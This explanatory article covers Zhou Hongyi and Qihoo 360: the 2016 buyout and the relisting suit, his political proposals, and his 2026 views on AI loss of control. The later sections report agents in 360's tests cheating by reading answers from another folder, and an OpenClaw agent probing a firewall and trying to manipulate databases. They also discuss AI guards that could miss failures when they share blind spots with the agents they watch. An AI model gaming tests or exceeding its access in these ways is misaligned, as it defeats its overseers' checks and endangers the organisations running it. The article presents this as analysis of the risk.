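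The buyers took a risk. They had borrowed $3 billion, China's stock markets fell heavily after the offer, and the regulator might have blocked a relisting. The price of $77 was reasonable by New York's standards, and nobody could have known in 2016 that investors would value the company at $62 billion. The harder question is whether the buyers were concealing a plan to relist in China when they asked the other shareholders to sell.

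### The shareholders' suit

Two investment firms, Altimeo Asset Management of France and ODS Capital of Florida, brought that question to a US court in August 2019. They sued the company, Zhou, Qi and Chen on behalf of investors who had sold between the signing of the agreement and its completion.

The case depended on the proxy materials, which the company sent to shareholders before the vote. These stated that the buyers did not have "any current plans, proposals or negotiations" for an extraordinary transaction such as a merger or reorganization. They also stated that after the buyout the management "may propose or develop plans", including a possible relisting on another internationally recognized exchange. Shareholders therefore knew that a relisting was possible, but the wording presented it as something the management might consider later.

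The investors offered three kinds of evidence that a plan already existed:

- Chinese news articles from November and December 2015 reported that the buyout plan sent to the buyers included a relisting.
- An expert said that a company typically needed at least a year, and usually longer, to get from first considering a backdoor listing to an agreement with a shell company.
- A former employee in the public relations department said that in mid-2015 Qi had told a meeting to keep quiet about the relisting plan.

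The expert's evidence looks weak because the SJEC announcement came almost 16 months after the buyout closed and 19 months after the vote. The company could have started from scratch after either date and still met the one-year minimum. The investors replied that reorganizing Qihoo 360's businesses was unusually complex and took extra time. The news articles are stronger evidence because they appeared before the vote and described a document that the buyers had received. But they were also public, which makes it harder to argue that the plan was secret.

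A district court in New York dismissed the suit in August 2020. It found the former employee's account unreliable and said the articles gave no terms or mechanics of a concrete plan. On 24 November 2021 the appeals court reversed the dismissal. Judge Menashi, writing for the court, held that the articles and the expert's timeline together supported a plausible inference that a concrete plan existed, so he did not need to decide whether to believe the former employee.

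The case went back to the district court, where Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled again on 21 March 2023. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Southern District Grants In Part, Denies In Part Chinese Internet Company's Motion* (2023), he held that the company's claim that the price was fair and its stated reasons for the buyout could mislead shareholders if it left out a plan to relist. The investors alleged that relisting was "a—if not the—main reason to go private". But he rejected their claim that the company had lied about having no viable alternatives, because they had not shown any way for all shareholders to keep their stakes and share in a later relisting.

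He also dismissed the claim of investors who had held their ADSs to the end and received $77, because it was guesswork that they would have got more if the buyout had failed. He let those who had sold on the market before completion proceed. The ADSs had closed as low as $67.83 in that period, and these sellers argued that honest documents would have kept the price nearer to $77. The ruling gives the critics only limited support, because the surviving claim was for a shortfall of up to roughly $9 per ADS, measured from the lowest close, and not for a share of the later rise in Shanghai.

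Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 ruling established that a plan existed. At this stage of a US case, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether those claims would amount to a valid case.

Qihoo 360 settled the case without a trial for $29.75 million, and the court gave final approval on 1 August 2024, according to Pomerantz LLP, the investors' law firm. The settlement also covered investors who had accepted the $77 buyout price, although the judge had dismissed their claims. Bloomberg Law's *Qihoo 360 Reaches $29 Million Settlement in Relisting Plan Suit* (2024) put the payment at about 2.45% of the damages the sellers sought, which implies a claim of about $1.2 billion. Such a small share suggests that the investors' lawyers saw a serious risk of losing, or of winning and failing to collect.

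The buyers probably expected from early on to relist in China. The press reported such a plan before the vote, other companies had already taken the same route, and investors who put billions into a private company usually want a way to sell. It is less clear whether they had a plan definite enough to make the proxy materials false.

### Qi's departure and the Entity List

Qi had come to run the group's security business for companies and government bodies, which later took the name Qi An Xin (奇安信). It operated separately from the 360 firm that listed in Shanghai. In April 2019 360 agreed to sell its remaining 22.59% stake in Qi An Xin for about 3.7 billion yuan, and in July 2020 Qi An Xin listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology firms. The arrangement fits poorly with Zhou's account of the move to China, because many of the sensitive customers he had in mind were Qi's. After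 the sale, 360 re-entered the corporate and government security market in competition with Qi, its co-founder.

On 22 May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that it would add 24 organizations and companies, including Qihoo 360, to its Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to send listed companies goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department gave the same reason for all 24, a "significant risk of supporting procurement of items for military end-use in China", and the listing took effect on 5 June. The listing makes Zhou's claim that the company's work was sensitive in the United States more believable, although it came nearly four years after the company left New York and so cannot have been a reason for leaving.

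## Political adviser and the turn to AI, 2018–2026

On 4 March 2018, four days after 360's debut in Shanghai, Zhou spoke at a panel discussion as a new member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), China's top political advisory body. All his proposals that year concerned cybersecurity, according to China Daily's *Voices of tech entrepreneurs from the two sessions* (2018).

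### What a member can do

The National Committee has more than 2,000 members and meets every spring, at about the same time as the national legislature. It has no legislative power of its own, according to Carbon Brief's *Chinese People’s Political Consultative Conference*. Members may comment on national policy, criticise the work of government bodies, join official inspections and submit proposals, but ministries do not have to take their advice. Under the charter published by CPPCC (2018), the committee's own Standing Committee, not the public, decides whom to admit.

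Zhou joined the CPPCC as a member of its 13th National Committee. The outgoing Standing Committee approved the full membership list in January 2018, according to CGTN's *Wang Yang becomes member of China's top political advisory body* (2018). He also belongs to the 14th National Committee, which first met in March 2023 and sits until March 2028. The CPPCC's website still described him as a member in March 2026, when it carried China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026).

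### His proposals

In 2018 Zhou complained that some organizations hid cyberattacks to escape legal liability. He asked for clear reporting procedures and heavier penalties for businesses that concealed cybercrimes, according to China Daily's *Political adviser’s cyber security proposal* (2018). He also wanted the state to encourage governments and businesses to use professional security services. In 2022 he proposed treating digital security as part of the country's new infrastructure. China Daily's *Zhou Hongyi, CPPCC member, founder and chairman of 360 Security Group* reports that he wanted every smart car to pass a compulsory digital "collision test" before going on sale in China.

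By March 2025 Zhou had turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and their tendency to produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucination. He argued that regulators should tolerate a moderate amount of it and let companies correct ordinary mistakes themselves, because too strict a demand for accuracy would limit the models' creativity. According to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), he hoped flexible rules would help more firms repeat the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models.

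Zhou's 2026 proposals dealt with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. He asked for public platforms where small firms could build agents cheaply. He also warned that attackers were using agents, and recommended state support for companies "with both security and AI capabilities" to develop defensive agents for critical infrastructure.

None of these reports mentions an official reply. The government's 2026 work report also promised faster use of agents, but it came out in the same week as Zhou's remarks, too soon to be a response. Across the CPPCC, members submitted 29,323 proposals during the 2018–2023 term and the committee filed 23,818 of them, according to CGTN's *How CPPCC proposals contribute to China's policymaking*. By the end of February 2023, the responsible bodies had "handled" 99.8% of them. A department can handle a proposal by answering it without adopting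 the idea, so the rate does not measure influence.

The charter forbids members to use their position "to pursue interests for themselves". More spending on security services would help 360, and few Chinese companies better fit the description of a firm with both security and AI skills. But members are supposed to represent their sectors, so some overlap with their own interests is intended, and many experts with no commercial interest also want companies to report attacks. The 2026 request for support is harder to separate from Zhou's business.

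### From Zhinao to agents

360 announced its AI strategy in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Under the strategy, which Zhou called "two wings", the company would put AI into practical uses first while also developing the core technology. That June it introduced a visual model in its 360 Zhinao (智脑) family, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. In March 2024 Zhou said he planned to open-source a Zhinao model with 7 billion parameters, which would let anyone download and run it. By January 2025 the company had a consumer product, Nano AI search, which Zhou promoted by giving away 100 new-energy cars.

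360 later gave up competing on large general-purpose models. Zhou said in October 2026 that he had chosen to focus on agent platforms and AI security, and that 360 did not need to be the star of the industry but had to survive the shift to AI.

The main security products came out on 24 June 2026. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) searches software for flaws, and Yitianzhen (仪天阵) automates defence by planning its own tasks, assessing alerts and coordinating the response. Zhou presented Tulongfeng as China's answer to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had restricted because it could find such flaws. He said Tulongfeng already had the same ability, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵* (2026), a piece of company publicity about the launch.

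At the launch, 360 said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. In September, 360 said in its publicity that the total had passed 10,000, but gave no new figure for confirmed flaws. Many of the unconfirmed flaws may be real, since confirmation takes time. But a count of flaws cannot show that Tulongfeng equals Mythos, because that would require testing both systems on the same software.

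There is better evidence that 360 is good at finding software flaws. Microsoft had credited it with dozens of discoveries by 2014. In March 2026, three months before the launch, the founder of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, confirmed that 360 had found a serious flaw in the program.

On 17 August 2026 Zhou wrote to all staff that 360 was "starting the business again with AI", under the English slogan "All in Agent". DoNews reported that he expected each manager that year to produce at least one new AI product or business innovation, rebuild one core process around AI, and personally do one substantial piece of work with AI. The results would count in annual reviews. He also planned fewer layers of management and more graduate recruits.

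### Why Zhou thinks loss of control is certain

Two months later Zhou gave his fullest account of the danger in a long interview with Liu Xiangming, co-founder of the technology news site 钛媒体. In the interview, which the site published as *周鸿祎谈AI* on 14 October 2026, he says that AI will certainly get out of control (失控) and that only the scale of the harm is uncertain. He says that if a pet mouse gets out of control, its owner loses a mouse, but that losing control of a tiger is more serious.

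He began with what AI can already do. He considered a chatbot's mistakes tolerable because they produce bad text, but an agent can press buttons and operate physical equipment through its links to the software of factories and cities. AI can also find software flaws faster and more cheaply than people can, and Zhou saw Mythos as the turning point. Attack skills have also become easy to copy. A human hacker who scores 100 points is rare, he said, but an attacker can make 1,000 copies of an AI hacker that scores 80 and run them around the clock.

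His fourth premise was that AI may improve itself, which is called recursive self-improvement. Zhou admitted that nobody had a mature method for this and that he was relying on what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported about their internal work. He compared the danger to that of viruses, which people can never wipe out because they evolve in response to each new drug.

In his view, these four points together show only that AI has great destructive power. To explain why it would go wrong, he described three routes:

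- **Misuse.** Criminals turn AI to their own ends. Zhou did not count this as the AI's fault and thought that developers could block it.
- **Random error.** A model calculates with probabilities, so it sometimes produces something nobody expected. People can anticipate some of these errors.
- **Pursuit of a goal by any means.** An agent takes a harmful step because the step helps it finish its task. Zhou considered this the most likely route.

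The last route comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving a result. If the reward depends only on the result, training also strengthens any shortcut that produced it. Zhou said that all of today's models therefore tend to pursue their goals by any means. In 360's safety tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder always went there first and cheated.

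He used the same reasoning to argue that a machine could turn on people without being conscious. An agent is useless without a goal, he said, but the goal gives it something like a will and, if strong enough, overrides the moral training that developers add. If a task takes ten steps, one of them may conflict with human interests. The agent needs no feelings to take that step, only a plan in which the step is useful. Zhou imagined a country asking an AI to solve global warming and the AI concluding that people were one of the variables.

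He added, however, that loss of control would probably not have such serious results today. He said the greatest danger was uncertainty, and gave the example of OpenClaw, which he called a geek's toy without a proper system of controls. He said that inside a company's network it had tested the firewall and tried to manipulate databases, probably as a means to some other end. 360 had decided against OpenClaw's design for its own workplace agent, Nano Work.

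Zhou's remedy is "using models to govern models" (以模治模). Companies would assign AI guards to their thousands of agents, watch what the agents did, stop them when necessary and shut down the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs. At a forum in September he had asked for controls that people could audit and use to intervene or block an agent, according to 第一财经's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026). In the interview he went further and said that only another group of AIs could fight an out-of-control AI.

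### American labs and open models

Zhou also thought American AI companies were exaggerating. He joked that a lab would now be embarrassed to claim artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, unless its model had escaped control or hacked something. He said the labs were pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes, partly for publicity. He believed they also wanted tougher sanctions to slow China's open models and strict rules to keep latecomers from catching up, as the nuclear powers had done with non-proliferation.

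The suspicion is partly reasonable, because a costly licensing rule hurts a small company more than a large one, and a warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power. But Zhou gave no evidence of what the labs intended, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. He accepted this, and rejected the view of some people in China that the whole subject was a trap, a "Star Wars 2.0". He said that loss of control was not a lie, although many of the stories were less mysterious than the labs made them sound.

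Scientists outside the labs share part of the concern. In April 2026 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, Zhang Yaqin and others met in London and signed a joint statement on AI-driven attacks. They warned that groups with limited technical skill could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Yao and Zhang work in China, so they are unlikely to have signed to protect American companies.

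Zhou's case also depends on claims by the labs he distrusts. He treats Mythos as proof that AI has overtaken human experts at finding flaws, and he believes what the labs say about self-improvement. If the labs exaggerate a great deal, two of his four premises become weaker, and so does the appeal of a Chinese Mythos.

He recommended open models for China and said they would "absolutely" win. He predicted that countries in China's Belt and Road programme would be the first to use them, as models under their own control. American institutions would then run them privately, companies would train them further on their own data, and eventually they would reach homes, robots and cars. He expected more than half of all AI use to be inside companies and households. He thought China's weak point was computing power, and suggested training models on American technology for the time being and running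 them on Chinese chips, although 360 has been on the US Entity List since 2020.

Zhou's enthusiasm for open models is hard to reconcile with his fear of AI hackers that can be copied. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a criminal's account, but it cannot recall a model that the criminal has already downloaded. Zhou treated the comparison of open models with nuclear proliferation as an American talking point, yet his own scenario of 1,000 tireless AI hackers supports it. Open models also help defenders, who can inspect them, adapt them and run them without sending private data to a supplier. These benefits may outweigh the danger, but Zhou did not compare the two.

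### How his views changed

In May 2023 Zhou called ChatGPT's latest version the smartest "person" on Earth and said that people who could not use it would lose out. By October 2026 he was mocking AI labs for weakening their definition of AGI. He said they had once defined it as an AI as brilliant as Einstein, but now defined it as a model with agents that could outdo an ordinary person. He also accused them of pretending that self-improvement must lead to AGI.

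Zhou moved from tolerating AI risk to being alarmed by it as agents spread. In April 2026 he forecast that China would have 10 billion agents within three to five years, and warned of uncertainty and new kinds of attack. 环球网's *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026) shows that he was already proposing "models to govern models" as the answer. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he still put development first, telling reporters that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (雷, 2026, *周鸿祎亮相WAIC 2026*). He also spoke there of avoiding the risk of loss of control, which three months later he described as a certainty.

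Zhou's position changed less than it appears. In 2025 he asked for tolerance of chatbots that made things up, and in October 2026 he still considered such errors bearable. He was now worried about the same unreliability in systems that could act. He also continued to support development, and sent the "All in Agent" letter between the two speeches.

### Error is not the same as loss of control

Whether Zhou is right that loss of control is certain depends on how broadly he defines it. If it includes any harmful mistake by any agent, he is almost certainly right. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every million tasks, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about 99.995% over 10 million tasks. With billions of agents at work, an accident would happen somewhere every day.

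By the same calculation, a company that runs 1,000 tasks has only a 0.1% chance of a failure. The calculation also doesn't show how bad the failure would be or whether anyone could stop it. Losing control of a machine usually means no longer being able to correct it, not just that it made a mistake. Zhou's remedy, agents that their owners can stop at any time, assumes that people can still correct them. His argument therefore supports the claim that agents are certain to make errors much better than the claim that people are certain to lose control of them.

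Agents' pursuit of goals is a more serious problem than random error because their failures need not be independent: agents with similar training may all find the same forbidden shortcut. The cheating in 360's tests shows that agents take shortcuts when they can, but not that moral training fails whenever a goal is strong. Zhou gave no figures for how often the training worked.

The guards are also models, so by Zhou's account they too make random errors and pursue goals by any means. A guard rewarded for keeping false alarms low could earn that reward by never raising an alarm. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and its guard misses one case in 100. If the two fail independently, one task in 100,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But if they share an underlying model and blind spots, the guard may miss most of the agent's failures, and the rate of unnoticed failures could stay close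 to one in 1,000.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering took a different view of agents in a March 2026 interview, published as China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Wu was not responding to Zhou, and Zhou does not want to remove people altogether. In June Zhou said that people would still have to evaluate, correct and train agents, and clean up after them. He argues for AI guards mainly because of speed, since no security team can read everything that thousands of agents do. The sandbox and the off switch are the safest parts of his plan, because they can work even when the guard's judgement is wrong.

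His diagnosis also matches 360's catalogue closely.

| Zhou's warning | What 360 offers |
|---|---|
| AI finds flaws faster than people | Tulongfeng, to find them first |
| AI attackers will overwhelm human defenders | Yitianzhen, to automate the defence |
| Agents without proper controls endanger companies | Nano Work, and guards for other agents |

Zhou could be right about the dangers even though 360 sells products to counter them. A security company may build products for the dangers it sees, and 360 has long experience of attacks. But 360 stands to gain from Zhou's warnings, which is the test he applies to the American labs. He too has asked a government for measures that would favour companies like his own, while telling his staff to go "all in" on the technology he warns about. 360's publicity in June and September did not say how often its guards missed a misbehaving agent, which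 would help buyers judge them.
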